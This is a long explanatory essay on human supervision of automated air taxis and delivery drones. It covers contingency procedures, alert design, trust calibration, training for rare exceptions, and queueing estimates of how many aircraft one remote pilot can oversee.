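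Early air taxis may nevertheless leave this task to people. ASSURE expects each aircraft to have its own remote pilot, who would be responsible for responding to advice from ACAS Xr, the FAA's collision-avoidance software for rotorcraft. It cites a 2023 study by Rorie and colleagues in which pilots did not fully follow such advice 10% to 18% of the time in most conditions. The rate reached 40% in one hovering condition, because the advice was to descend when the aircraft was already low.

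The study supports taking people out of the task, because pilots who ignore good advice make collisions more likely. But pilots who refuse to descend towards the ground may be correcting a mistake in the advice. Software that carries out its own advice would prevent both responses, so designers need to fix the low-altitude advice first. ASSURE also reports that onboard radar produces false alarms from clutter (unwanted echoes), and suggests filtering them or adding data from ground radar.

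An air taxi that loses its link may have to finish its flight alone, so it needs to be able to avoid traffic automatically. ASSURE concludes that systems based only on ACAS Xr don't provide everything required. Once the aircraft has this ability, there is little benefit in making it wait for a pilot's response, even when the link is working.

Ryan reports that the proposed Part 108 would require some crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position to give way to drones. The exceptions include aircraft near airports and over the most densely populated areas. But a pilot can hardly give way to a small drone they haven't seen, so the drone would still need to detect the crewed aircraft.

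There is usually more time to choose an emergency landing site. The software needs an estimate of how far the damaged aircraft can still fly and a list of possible landing sites. It can discard those out of reach and choose the one that least endangers people on the ground. ASSURE describes flight planners adding emergency sites to a route before departure, which leaves less to work out after a fault. On arrival, onboard sensors can check whether the landing area is clear, and the aircraft needs enough charge left to go elsewhere if it isn't.

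McSwain and colleagues report that NASA used both programs when it flew small drones at its Langley range with no human observer directly watching the aircraft or the airspace. ICAROUS helped keep the drones clear of traffic, and Safe2Ditch helped reduce the risk to people below. The drones also had support from ground radar and radio receivers, so the flights are evidence for the whole combination but not for either program alone.

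### A missed approach

A closed landing pad is a good example of a contingency that people and software can share. An aircraft that cannot land safely breaks off its approach, then either tries again or goes elsewhere. In a joint project between NASA and Wisk, Tripathi, Garber and colleagues planned how air taxis could do this (*Missed Approach Procedures in Advanced Air Mobility*). The causes they list include dangerous weather, an unstable approach, debris or animals on the pad, and a missing or cancelled permission to land.

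| | First automated flights, planned for around 2028 | Later, with much denser traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Who detects the problem? | The aircraft or the vertiport's automation | The aircraft, the vertiport's automation or a person |
| Who decides to break off? | The aircraft, sometimes on the vertiport's advice | Usually the aircraft, a pilot on board or the vertiport manager; the fleet manager or operator may also do so |
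| Who decides what happens next? | Air traffic control, if the vertiport can offer another landing slot | Vertiport automation and a traffic service, with the fleet manager or operator |
| Who needs to know? | Controllers, the vertiport and any other affected aircraft | The traffic service and the vertiport; the other vertiport after a diversion; controllers if the disruption spreads |

For the first flights, Tripathi and colleagues assume that a missed approach affects no more than one other air taxi and leaves at least about five minutes to adjust that aircraft's path. That easily meets the time test, even if the pilot is busy for the first 90 seconds. The aircraft on approach has to break off at once, so the plan gives it a published procedure to follow without asking anyone first. In the later version of the plan, the procedure keeps the aircraft inside a protected area around the vertiport,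 where it can rejoin the queue or hold until a slot is free.

The aircraft tries again to land if the vertiport can offer a slot within a reasonable time, or if the traffic service finds a later slot that would take less time than diverting. It diverts if there is no slot, or if the available slot would take longer than diverting and exceed the aircraft's endurance.

These rules do not cover every case. Suppose waiting would take 12 minutes and diverting would take 8, and the aircraft has enough charge for either. Unless 12 minutes counts as a reasonable wait, none of the rules clearly applies. Passengers might prefer to wait because it gets them to their destination, while the operator might need the aircraft elsewhere. Both choices are safe and there is time to ask, so this would be a good exception to pass to the remote pilot.

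NASA tested a simpler response in flight with drones weighing about 30 pounds. In one run that McSwain and colleagues describe, a drone was about three minutes into a seven-minute flight when the vertiport manager saw a simulated hazard and closed the vertiport for 60 seconds. The fleet manager rescheduled the landing for a minute later. The remote pilot then slowed the drone from 14 knots to 10, and it arrived at the new time.

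The published speeds give a rough estimate of how long these three people had. If the drone slowed from 14 knots to 10 and held that speed until landing, it would have to slow down at least two and a half minutes before the original landing time to arrive a full minute later. About four minutes remained when the vertiport closed, which left roughly 90 seconds to notice, replan, pass on the message and act. The 40-second response in the earlier example would fit within that time, but after the 130-second response the drone would have had to hold or break off its approach.

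Each drone in the test had its own pilot, so the test does not show that one pilot could have handled the closure for several drones. NASA flew up to five drones at once, but every run with five live drones was designed to be uneventful, and runs with a diversion had at most three. Tripathi and colleagues also expect people to move from in the loop to on the loop, where they would still actively monitor the traffic.

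### Coordination surprises

Each person in the vertiport test depended on a message from someone else. Even when everyone's task is sensible, a procedure can fail because a message arrives late or two people are working from different plans.

In *Computational Simulation of Distributed Work as a Discovery Tool for Envisioning Future Operations* (2025), Abhinay Paladugu, Alicia Fernandes and Martijn Ijtsma looked for such failures using Work Models that Compute, a framework that simulates who does each task, when they do it and what information they need. According to CSEL, their laboratory at Ohio State University, they turned written procedures for air-taxi contingencies into a computer model, chose scenarios and test conditions, then ran the model to see how the work unfolded.

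The simulations revealed trade-offs between alternative designs, parts of the written procedures that were too vague to simulate without clarification, and interactions that could lead to "coordination surprises". CSEL stresses that the method is for discovering problems and does not validate a system. A smooth simulation doesn't prove that real pilots and controllers would manage equally well.

A lost link could cause such a surprise. Suppose a remote pilot sends a new route just as the link fails. The pilot believes the aircraft received it and tells the controller, who clears other traffic from the new route. If the message never arrived, the aircraft follows the old route, even though everyone did their own task correctly. A confirmation from the aircraft would help, but the link might fail before it gets back. The procedure therefore needs a rule for which route to keep clear when nobody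 knows whether the message arrived, and keeping both clear may be safest.

Paladugu, Fernandes and colleagues (2023) also simulated lost link with the same framework in an earlier study, *Evaluating Envisioned Air Mobility Architectures Using Computational Simulations of Work*. They modelled a proposed procedure for airspace around Dallas and Fort Worth, varying the tasks and authority of pilots, operators, service providers and vertiports to see which arrangements fitted the pace of the emergency. Such simulations are useful before companies settle their procedures. Some companies have yet to publish theirs. For example, SkyGrid's *Enabling Scalable Urban Air Mobility Through Automated Flight Rules White Paper* (2026) leaves contingency procedures to later publications.

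### Failures that the automation does not detect

Over-the-loop operation assumes that the automation can detect situations it cannot handle. If it does not detect a failure, no alert sounds, and a pilot who is waiting for one has no particular reason to look at that aircraft.

In NASA's simulation, the vertiport software approved take-off and landing times without allowing for the time drones spend taxiing, which its designers had left out of the calculation. Petty and colleagues report that some drones then took off and landed so close together that they lost their required separation. The software had no malfunction to report because it was working as designed.

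Jamming of a navigation receiver is much easier to detect than spoofing. A jammed receiver loses its signal, which software can treat as a warning. A spoofed receiver still has a signal and reports a plausible but wrong position, so the automation can detect the error only by comparing that position with data from another source, such as a laser scan of the ground or the aircraft's motion sensors.

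Another simulation tested how well a team could find a hidden fault. Amy Pritchett's group at Penn State used Work Models that Compute to simulate five electric drones making 60 cookie delivery flights in a day. One drone had a degraded battery that would eventually make it depart without enough energy to finish its flight. Neogi and colleagues report that no form of monitoring detected the problem perfectly. Detection depended on who had which information and when they checked, and extra monitoring gave the team more work.

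Battery capacity loss is a familiar problem, but there may be other risks that nobody has identified. Mudumba's *Automated Contingency Management for Passenger-Carrying Urban Air Mobility Operations* calls these "unknown-unknowns" and separates them from known risks and known gaps in knowledge. Air taxis have little accident history that could help identify them. Computer-checked safety analysis doesn't remove the difficulty. Neogi and colleagues describe work by Iowa State researchers, who found that such analysis can't be trusted if the model leaves out a dangerous scenario.

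One way to catch faults that the main system misses is to add an independent monitor, which checks that system using different sensors and software. This is more useful than adding a second copy of the same equipment, because the two systems are less likely to miss the same faults. For example, if the main system misses one fault in 100, the monitor misses one in ten, and their misses are unrelated, only one fault in 1,000 escapes both. But if both rely on the same navigation receiver, a false signal can cause errors in both systems that the monitor can't detect.

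Designers can also choose conservative triggers. The aircraft could call the pilot whenever its sensors disagree slightly, or whenever the wind exceeds anything in its test flights, even if it has detected no fault. The case for such triggers is fairly strong because the software doesn't have to identify what is wrong, only detect that conditions are outside the range for which its designers have evidence. It can still miss an unfamiliar problem in apparently ordinary conditions, as the taxiing error shows.

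Conservative triggers also take up the pilot's time. If ten aircraft each raise one false alarm an hour and each alarm takes 40 seconds to handle, the pilot loses 400 seconds, or about 11% of the hour. The pilot then takes longer to reach real exceptions, and some that would have passed the time test will fail it.

Software can reduce false alarms by learning when a pilot wants an alert. Collins Aerospace and its partners trained an agent to learn one pilot's preferences for alerts about position errors during landing. According to Neogi and colleagues, false alarms fell when the agent could learn different tolerances for different phases of flight. However, the final thresholds depended partly on the starting values, and the researchers had no firm rule for when to stop training. A pilot with ten aircraft also has good reason to prefer fewer alerts, so thresholds learned from that pilot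 could hide faults.

The claim that automation detects its own limits is thus believable for limits that designers have described and tested, but much weaker for the rest. The best protection against unforeseen faults is a margin that applies on every flight, whether or not the software has found a problem. For example, extra battery charge helps with both an unexpected headwind and a weak battery that no monitor has detected, and a route away from crowds reduces the harm from a crash, whatever its cause.

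## What a pilot who is not watching needs in order to step in

Spare battery charge and safe defaults keep an aircraft out of danger while it waits for a decision. The remote pilot may have spent the past hour on other aircraft, and may have two minutes to understand a problem that the software could not resolve. Being ready to step in is much harder than being available, and it depends on what the alert contains, which commands the pilot can send, how far the pilot trusts the automation and how recently they practised.

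### Why passive monitoring leaves people unprepared

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay mainly about industrial plants. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the rest to the operator, who must also watch the machine and take over when it fails. But skills fade without use, and an operator who has not been controlling the process has no up-to-date picture of it. Bainbridge observed that plant operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing. A remote pilot with a two-minute deadline does not have that time. She concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs help, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

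Attention fades faster than the other things a pilot needs in order to step in. *Attentional Considerations in Advanced Air Mobility Operations* (Sato, Politowicz and colleagues) cites research from 1948 showing that people's ability to detect signals can drop within half an hour. Over-the-loop operation partly avoids this problem because the automation does the detecting. A loud enough alert can bring the pilot's attention back in a second or two, but understanding takes longer to return.

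Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris studied that delay in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Participants made navigation decisions with an expert system at one of five levels of automation, from no help to a system that decided everything. The system then failed, and they had to decide alone. Lower situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and people who had kept more control over the decisions lost less awareness. Participants had generally seen the relevant information but understood it less well. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that participants had switched from working through decisions to receiving them.

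Endsley and David Kaber reported a related experiment in 1999, in which people and software worked out how to eliminate targets. According to Sato and colleagues, more automation improved performance and lowered workload as long as the automation worked. After a failure, people recovered more slowly if they had been working at intermediate or high levels of automation. But their understanding was better at those levels, which is hard to reconcile with the 1995 result.

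Both experiments found slow responses after a failure, but their results on understanding conflict, so the slow response is the safer finding to design around. Neither experiment put pilots in charge of several aircraft, and they can't show how many seconds the delay would last in a control room.

### Interruptions from other aircraft

While a pilot helps one aircraft, the others keep flying, and the pilot's memory of them goes out of date. *NASA Study* (Chancey and Politowicz, 2024) cites a 2014 experiment by Gartenberg and colleagues in which students watched up to three videos and half of the students were interrupted. The interrupted students understood the situation less well, but their grasp of individual facts was not significantly worse. Endsley and Kiris had found much the same. An alert that only repeats an aircraft's altitude and speed may therefore give the pilot the information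 they are least likely to be missing.

Chancey and Politowicz designed a stricter test for people with pilot or drone-operator experience. Participants watch ten-minute recordings of two or four air taxis. A memory task interrupts them for short or long periods, frequently or rarely, and requires them to remember where a symbol appeared three steps earlier. The recording then freezes, and they answer questions about where each aircraft is, which way it is turning and which sector it will enter next. When Chancey and Politowicz presented the design in October 2024, they had tested eight of 30 participants and had no results to report.

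Vibration might help a pilot find the problem. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) had 18 students and research staff monitor one simulated vehicle, either a car or a drone, while up to three others converged on it. Participants used screens, a vest that vibrated on the side the hazard was coming from, or both. The vest raised their self-rated awareness without adding workload. They rated their awareness lower and their workload higher with the drone, which had 14 possible hazards at three heights, than with the car, which had eight on one level.

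Participants whose screens were switched off rated their awareness higher than people who could see the scene did. This is a reason for caution, because Wang and colleagues cite evidence that the rating scale follows confidence more closely than knowledge. The hazards also started about 50 metres away and approached at 15 metres per second, arriving in just over three seconds. Nobody could have intervened in that time, and participants only had to report what they perceived. The experiment supports using touch to point someone in the right direction, but provides little evidence about whether they then understand the problem.

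Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte (2025) used a more objective measure in *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness*. They asked a pilot where particular drones were and measured how long the pilot's gaze took to respond as the number of drones increased. An operator could use the same method to check whether its alerts lead pilots to the right aircraft quickly.

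Another approach is to give the pilot enough regular tasks to stay informed. At the July 2025 meeting of the m:N Working Group, a panel of aviation regulators discussed how people supervising highly automated aircraft need such tasks to maintain situation awareness, and how this affects how many aircraft each person can supervise. On this view, the routine confirmations in Boeing's air-taxi plan help somewhat to prepare the pilot to step in, although they also take up the pilot's time.

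Routine work has limited value, because a pilot who confirms a landing slot for one aircraft learns nothing about the battery of another. It does more to keep the pilot aware of the conditions all the flights share: the wind, the traffic and which landing sites are open. Pilots need support even with these. In Oregon State University's trials, the Wing pilots' awareness was lowest when the weather changed, until they got better briefings. The alert has to supply the information specific to one aircraft, because a pilot over the loop starts with almost none of it.

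### What an alert should contain

In a 2021 simulation at the control room for remote drone flights at NASA's Langley Research Center, six operators completed 108 runs. They rated the room highly overall but gave lower scores to two aspects of its messages. In *A Remote Vehicle Operations Center's Role In Collecting Human Factors Data*, Buck, Chancey and colleagues concluded that displays should explain how to fix a problem, not just state that one exists, and that messages should be clear and concise. These aims can conflict because instructions take up space.

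Suppose, with invented numbers, that an air taxi is approaching a vertiport called Harbor when staff find debris on the landing pad. The aircraft can fly for nine more minutes before it uses its final reserve. A vertiport called North is five minutes away. Another, West, is seven minutes away but closer to where the passengers are going. To keep a one-minute margin, the aircraft must leave for West within one minute or for North within three.

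A good alert would immediately show which aircraft had been denied landing, why, how much battery it had left and which other sites were within reach. A bad alert would be a red banner with the words "ERROR: LANDING DENIED" and a button to dismiss it. The pilot would have to find out which aircraft it concerned, open that aircraft's display and look for the rest, and West would probably be out of range before the pilot had finished.

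| What the pilot needs to know | What the alert shows |
|---|---|
| Which aircraft | Taxi 3, four passengers, highlighted on the map |
| What happened | Harbor pad closed: debris |
| How long remains | 3:00 to decide, counting down |
| What the aircraft will do by default | Hold, land if Harbor reopens, otherwise leave for North at 0:00 |
| Which options are feasible | West, if chosen within 1:00; North, within 3:00. Both pads reserved |
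| How sure the automation is | Closure confirmed by staff; reopening in 2 minutes is an unconfirmed estimate |

The most useful line in an alert for a busy pilot is the default, which is what the aircraft will do if the pilot doesn't respond. If the default is to go to North and that is acceptable, the pilot can leave this aircraft alone and continue helping another. Without that line, every alert seems to need an immediate answer.

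Each option needs its own deadline because the options expire at different times. In the earlier time-test example, a free pilot needed 40 seconds to respond and a busy pilot needed 130. The free pilot can choose West with 20 seconds to spare, but West has expired by the time the busy pilot opens the alert after 90 seconds. The display has to remove it, or the pilot may waste the remaining time on an option the aircraft can no longer carry out.

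The system has to show how certain it is of each statement separately. A single figure such as "87% confident" would hide the difference between a closure that somebody has seen and a reopening time that is a guess. Percentages are useful only if designers have checked that statements marked 80%, for example, turn out to be true about 80% of the time. Rare exceptions seldom provide enough cases for this check, so it's often better to give the source ("confirmed by staff") and let the pilot judge.

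Sometimes the automation can't identify the cause of a problem. For example, if satellite navigation and the motion sensors disagree about an aircraft's position by 200 metres, the alert should show both positions and the distance between them. Showing only the likelier position would be simpler, but it would hide the disagreement the pilot needs to judge.

A pilot may also ask why the aircraft acted as it did. *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer, 2020), a study of drone teams for search and rescue, recommends that an explanation include what the drone knew at the time, what it decided and why. In the Harbor example, "holding because the pad is closed and the battery allows three minutes" covers all three in one line.

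The surrounding display determines how quickly the pilot can use the alert. According to *FleetScape* (2026), many interfaces for drone fleets split information between camera feeds, data panels and flat maps, so the operator has to combine it mentally. Opening an alert should therefore bring up the map, route and landing sites for that aircraft together.

An earlier warning could give the pilot more time. In 2022 slides on using a human as a failsafe, NASA proposed diagnostics that would spot trends before they triggered an alert and suggest likely remedies. For example, the pilot might learn that a battery is warming up five minutes before it gets hot enough to trigger an alert. But many such trends never become problems, and a pilot with ten aircraft could soon have a screen full of them.

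### NASA's experience with MPATH

NASA's experimental control software is competently designed but falls well short of such an alert. *MPATH (Measuring Performance for Autonomy Teaming with Humans) Ground Control Station* (Politowicz, Chancey and colleagues, 2023) describes a modified version of QGroundControl, a widely used open-source program. The team ran design and development contests with 96 participants and combined features from the best entries. MPATH grouped related information in movable panels beside a map. Two panels covered NASA's programs ICAROUS, which avoids traffic, and Safe2Ditch, which handles emergency landings. MPATH could colour the headings that ICAROUS classed as unsafe, draw the new route and list the three best emergency landing sites.

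Six Langley operators used MPATH for 17 simulated flights each, and seven used it to fly real drones, always controlling one aircraft at a time. They then scored 18 statements from 1 to 7. Average ratings for usability and the interface were high, but ratings fell below the midpoint for whether error messages clearly showed how to fix problems and whether on-screen messages were clear. Buck and colleagues reported the same two weaknesses for the control room as a whole, but this adds little evidence because their six operators were probably the same six people.

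The operators' comments are more informative than the scores. Operators usually got several nuisance alerts during a flight. They could not always see where an aircraft was heading when it avoided traffic by itself, or which emergency site it had chosen, and had to compare latitudes and longitudes to identify the sites. This was partly because the aircraft weren't set up to send the data that the new panels needed. The complaints therefore show what happens when this information is missing, but not whether the panels would have solved the problem.

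One operator found out only after the flight that the control station had lost its link. Another noticed a lost link and was told that this was normal. The second case is arguably more worrying, because the operator learned to ignore a message that might matter on the next flight.

Politowicz and colleagues also had one operator control two aircraft, one real and one simulated, in an assessment with no participants from outside the research team. The operator needed to be more aware of the aircraft that was not selected, and needed a way to switch between aircraft with one click. Pop-up alerts got in the way of switching. The researchers recommended that the operator confirm which aircraft is selected before sending any command, since a correct command to the wrong aircraft could be dangerous.

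In MPATH, the operator confirms actions by moving a slider. The recommendations include a warning that someone who has done this hundreds of times may move the slider as soon as it appears, without reading what it will do. A confirmation step works better if its content changes, for example by showing "Taxi 3 to North, landing in 5 minutes" beside the route on the map.

Researchers from Langley and the Florida Institute of Technology looked at larger numbers of aircraft in another MPATH paper, which they presented at the SciTech Forum, an aerospace conference, in Orlando. According to Aerospace America, they ran simulations with several aircraft per operator and showed operators static mock-ups of the display. When the mock-ups went from four aircraft to ten, operators worried about the amount of information and expected their attention to suffer. The researchers thought the increase would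 "fundamentally change the task" and probably require a new interface. Operators also consistently said they could not monitor several aircraft at once and would have to leave routine work to the automation.

Operators were reacting to still pictures of a display designed for active monitoring, and nobody measured whether they would miss anything. That is too little to support the conclusion, drawn by a consultant who attended the presentation, that more than four aircraft would be problematic. Michael Politowicz, one of the paper's co-authors, told Aerospace America that the number depends on what the operator has to do. The operators' reactions are good evidence against simply adding more panels to an existing screen. A display for ten aircraft over the loop might show only ten small symbols most of the time.

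### A few high-level commands

Once the pilot understands the exception, they have to tell the aircraft what to do. Three commands would cover most cases: divert to a named site, hold, and land now. Each gives the aircraft a goal and leaves the turns, speeds and descent to the software. The software can also check the battery and the route before accepting the command.

This pilot would be poorly placed to steer an aircraft by hand. A one-second delay on the C2 link hardly affects a diversion, but an air taxi cruising at 110 knots covers about 57 metres in that time, so a pilot steering it would always be reacting to where it was a second ago. Steering also needs continuous attention, leaving none for the other aircraft, and relies on a skill that the job otherwise never uses.

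A useful test of a command is whether the aircraft would stay safe if it received no further commands. "Divert to North" passes because the aircraft can complete the manoeuvre without further contact. "Turn left 20 degrees" fails unless the software has a rule for when to stop following that heading. Boeing's design needs such a rule because it lets the pilot enter headings and altitudes when a controller wants an immediate change, and the link could fail just afterwards.

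"Land now" needs a precise definition because it could mean landing at the nearest vertiport, in the nearest field or directly below the aircraft. The pilot may have only seconds to choose, so the station should show the proposed site before the pilot commits to it.

Wisk's air taxi supervisor is a clear example of this role. Under Boeing's plan, the supervisor may override the aircraft but not fly it. Wisk's *Putting the Human into Autonomous Flight with Human Oversight* calls the supervisor's instructions "direct commands", but in its example the supervisor chooses another landing site when the original one becomes unavailable, and the aircraft flies itself there.

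Military research has used a similar division of work. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating complex engineering and operations, recommends that people keep control of the mission's purpose, limits, exceptions and authorisation, while the aircraft handle urgent movements. It cites a programme by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which one commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, including in trials without communications or GPS. Aircraft that lose contact can work only from the goals they already have.

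Some commands change what the automation may do later. In one of Agrawal and colleagues' examples, a drone with a low battery would normally return to its launch point, but a person could forbid this while the drone is doing something critical. Another example, from discussions with the US Navy, is a drone that finds someone overboard with no other help nearby. It would stay and eventually land in the water as a beacon unless a person restored its permission to return. Such changes are powerful and easy to forget, especially for a pilot handling several aircraft, so they should expire at the end of the flight or sooner.

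The MPATH operators asked for more direct control than this, including an emergency return command that took less than five seconds and manual control of the descent rate to avoid traffic. Both requests make sense for someone who has been watching a single drone. A pilot over the loop would respond too late to avoid traffic by controlling the descent, and providing that control might encourage designers to count on the pilot to do so.

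Direct control can help when the aircraft is slow or stationary, the pilot has a good view and the software is wrong about something the pilot can see. For example, a delivery drone hovering above a garden may be about to lower its parcel onto a washing line. Even then, moving the target two metres on the screen and letting the drone fly there is better than steering it. If a problem needs several minutes of close attention, somebody else has to take over either the aircraft in trouble or the pilot's other aircraft.

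### Trust that matches the automation

A good alert doesn't help if the pilot dismisses it unread or accepts every proposal without thinking. John Lee and Katrina See, in *Trust in Automation* (2004), describe trust as calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Over-reliance means depending on the automation where it is unreliable, and under-reliance means rejecting help that is sound. Trust has to match capability for each function and situation. Software that chooses good landing sites in calm weather may choose badly in a gale, so a pilot who trusts it equally in both may over-rely on it in the gale.

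Reliable automation encourages over-reliance. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh showed this in a simple flight simulation in 1993. Participants did other tasks while automation monitored the engines and occasionally failed. They detected about 82% of the failures when the automation's reliability varied, but only about 33% when it stayed constant. Sato and colleagues cite work in which people handled the first failure worse than later ones, which gives operators a reason to have pilots experience their first failure in a simulator.

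False alarms have the opposite effect, and they are hard to avoid when real faults are rare. Suppose a serious fault occurs on one flight in 1,000, and a monitor catches 99% of these faults but also raises a false alarm on 1% of normal flights. Over 1,000 flights, pilots would get about one real alert and ten false ones, so a pilot who dismissed every alert without reading it would be right about ten times out of eleven. If designers cut false alarms to 0.1% of normal flights, about half of the alerts would be real.

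Politowicz and colleagues suggest letting operators mute a nuisance message for the rest of a flight, with a quick way to restore it. This prevents one bad sensor from making operators distrust all the other alerts. However, muting a message across ten aircraft could hide a true warning from one of them, so the mute should apply to one aircraft only.

Explanations can correct both errors if they give the pilot something to check. A pilot who reads "Diverting to North because of wind at Harbor" can compare the wind with another station's reading. But an explanation can also make a mistake more convincing. A drone with a false satellite position can give a reason for its route that follows logically from that position. Telling the pilot the source of the information is therefore often more useful than explaining the reasoning, because the pilot can then look for independent evidence.

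How much a pilot relies on the automation can also change how much it is allowed to do. Agrawal and colleagues describe giving a drone more permissions after it has classified objects accurately, and withdrawing them in weather that its vision software hasn't been suitably trained for. For a commercial fleet, setting such limits in the operating rules is safer than leaving them to each pilot, who sees only a small share of the flights and may give too much weight to a recent success or failure.

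Questionnaires are a poor way to find out whether trust is calibrated, since pilots can say they trust a system and still override it. It is better for the operator to mix sound and flawed proposals in a simulator and record how often pilots accept the sound ones and reject the flawed ones. Suppose a new display raises acceptance of sound proposals from 85% to 95% but lowers rejection of flawed ones from 80% to 50%. Pilots now trust the automation more, but their trust is worse calibrated for flawed proposals, where calibration matters most.

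### Practice for rare events

The same NASA slides from 2022 list keeping staff trained when they rarely take over among the barriers to supervising several small drones. To estimate roughly how rarely that might be, suppose that one flight in 1,000 produces an exception. A pilot supervising ten drones on 20-minute flights would oversee 210 flights in seven hours and get an exception about every five shifts. A pilot supervising three air taxis on half-hour flights would oversee 42 and get one about every 24 shifts. If there are ten equally common kinds of exception, the drone pilot would meet each kind about every 48 shifts and the air-taxi pilot about once in a working year.

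Pilots who oversee more aircraft therefore get more practice, which is a small advantage of high ratios. The extra practice doesn't help with the rarest emergencies, which most pilots would never meet at work.

Airline pilots provide the best available evidence on which skills fade. Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots' hand-flying and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even when they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. Over-the-loop operation relies on these weaker skills, because it removes the hand-flying and leaves the mental tasks.

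Drills can help, but predictable ones may not prepare pilots for emergencies they don't expect. In another experiment, published in 2013, Casner, Richard Geven and Kent Williams gave 18 airline pilots familiar emergencies, such as an engine failure on take-off. The pilots responded well when an emergency arose as it had in training. When it came unexpectedly, their responses were less appropriate and varied more from pilot to pilot. Drills for remote pilots should therefore vary the timing, the aircraft and the fault, and should start while the pilot is busy with something else.

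Rotation also has some experimental support. In 1996 Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Molloy had people monitor an automated engine task while doing other work. Participants detected few failures during the first 40 minutes. Some then did the engine task by hand for ten minutes, and afterwards they detected significantly more failures than those whose task had stayed automated. The experiment tested only monitoring within a single session, so it doesn't show that rotation preserves a skill for months.

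It is also unclear what a remote pilot would rotate to, because an air taxi like Wisk's has no manual controls. The pilot could make some decisions that the automation could make alone, such as choosing between two safe landing sites, and then see what the automation would have chosen. This exercises the right skill and gives the pilot regular evidence of how good the software's choices are. It also adds work and leads to some worse choices, so it suits quiet periods and decisions in which every option is safe.

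Neither method covers exceptions that nobody has imagined. Bainbridge argued in 1983 that instructors can't simulate unknown faults, so operators need general strategies as well as practised responses. For a remote pilot, a general strategy might be to check that the default is safe, find out how long it will remain safe, and look for a second source before believing a surprising reading.

Operators could adapt a form of on-the-job practice from airport security. Software inserts pictures of fictional weapons into the X-ray images of real bags, and screeners learn immediately afterwards whether they spotted them. A control room could insert a fictional aircraft with a fictional exception during a quiet period and time the pilot's response. The software would have to withdraw the drill as soon as a real exception arose. Too many drills would also teach pilots, as false alarms do, that most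 alerts are not real.

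## How many aircraft one remote pilot can supervise

Monk, Rorie and colleagues reported in *A Detect and Avoid System in the Context of Multiple-Unmanned Aircraft Systems* that military drone pilots in a NASA simulator said three aircraft were about the most they could comfortably manage. Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024) reported in *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* that Wing's remote pilots supervised an average of 76 simulated delivery drones with normal workload. The gap is mostly due to the work each extra aircraft added, which was considerable for the military pilots and almost none for Wing's. Differences in skill or equipment explain little of it.

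Researchers hold two views about what limits the number of aircraft one pilot can supervise. The older view is that performance falls as the number of aircraft rises, because each one adds something to check and remember, and switching between them takes time. The newer view is that the number matters only through the work the aircraft generate. Saephan and Sadler write that NASA's m:N Working Group suggested workload depends on how many exceptions need a person. According to the group's summary of its July 2025 meeting, Julie Adams of Oregon State University argued that communication requirements affected workload and performance more than the number of aircraft did.

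The two views make the same prediction when every aircraft needs regular attention, because doubling the aircraft then doubles the work. Much of the older evidence comes from such jobs. ASSURE's *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements for Multi-UAS Components* reviewed about 100 papers for the FAA and found mostly studies of surveillance and search, in which operators had to look for targets as well as supervise aircraft. It found little research on controlling several aircraft from take-off to landing.

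### Fan-out

In the early 2000s the computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich estimated how many robots one person could run, a number they called "fan-out":

fan-out = NT / IT + 1

Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can work without attention, and interaction time (IT) is how long the operator then needs to set it going again. If a robot works alone for nine minutes after each minute of attention, the operator can serve nine others in the meantime, so the fan-out, the number of robots one operator can handle, is ten.

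This calculation assumes that no two robots need attention at the same time. Mary Cummings and colleagues later added the time that robots spend waiting for a busy operator, which lowers the estimated number of robots one operator can supervise. Estimating that wait requires a model of how requests for attention queue.

### A queue with one pilot

Saephan and Sadler took such a model from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. Tasks arrive from all the aircraft, and the remote pilot handles them one at a time while the rest wait. The model is called M/M/1. The two Ms mean that arrivals and handling times are random, and the 1 means that there is one pilot.

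It is reasonable to assume that radio calls arrive more or less at random for a pilot with many aircraft. Each air taxi makes its calls at fixed points along its route, but the aircraft are at different points on the route, so the pilot can't easily tell when the next call will come.

The model needs only two quantities. The arrival rate, λ, is the number of tasks that arise per second. The service rate, μ, is the number the pilot could complete per second without a break, so the average task takes 1/μ seconds. The pilot's utilisation is

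ρ = λ / μ

and the average time from the moment a task arises until the pilot finishes it is

W = 1 / (μ − λ)

The average number of tasks waiting is

Lq = ρ² / (1 − ρ)

(Saephan and Sadler also print this as λ²/(μ − λ), which lacks a factor of μ in the denominator.) As the arrival rate approaches the service rate, the denominators shrink towards zero and the delays grow without limit. A pilot needs spare time because tasks come in bunches, and quiet periods cannot be used to handle tasks that have not yet arrived.

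Suppose an air taxi needs seven radio calls during a 20-minute flight, or about one every 171 seconds. NASA measured the call lengths below for four and twelve aircraft, but the 14 seconds for eight aircraft is an assumption.

| Aircraft | Average call | Utilisation (ρ) | Average time to finish a call (W) | Calls waiting (Lq) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14.6 s | 0.34 | 22 s | 0.2 |
| 8 | 14 s | 0.65 | 40 s | 1.2 |
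| 12 | 13.6 s | 0.95 | 285 s | 19 |

Going from four aircraft to eight adds 18 seconds to the average time to complete a call, while going from eight to twelve adds about four minutes. With twelve aircraft, the average call takes longer to complete than the 171 seconds between calls from the same aircraft. A typical air taxi would therefore reach its next reporting point before the pilot had finished the call from the previous one, and might have to hold in the air until a controller let it through. Thirteen aircraft would create more work than the pilot has time for, so the queue of calls would keep growing for the rest of the shift.

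The fan-out formula gives a limit of about twelve aircraft for these same calls, but the service breaks down at that number. The formula finds how many aircraft would keep the pilot busy all the time, and when the pilot is always busy, every aircraft that calls has to wait.

In this model, about one task in 20 takes more than three times the average, or just over a minute with four aircraft and two minutes with eight. With eight aircraft, a task with a two-minute deadline would therefore miss it about once in 20 times.

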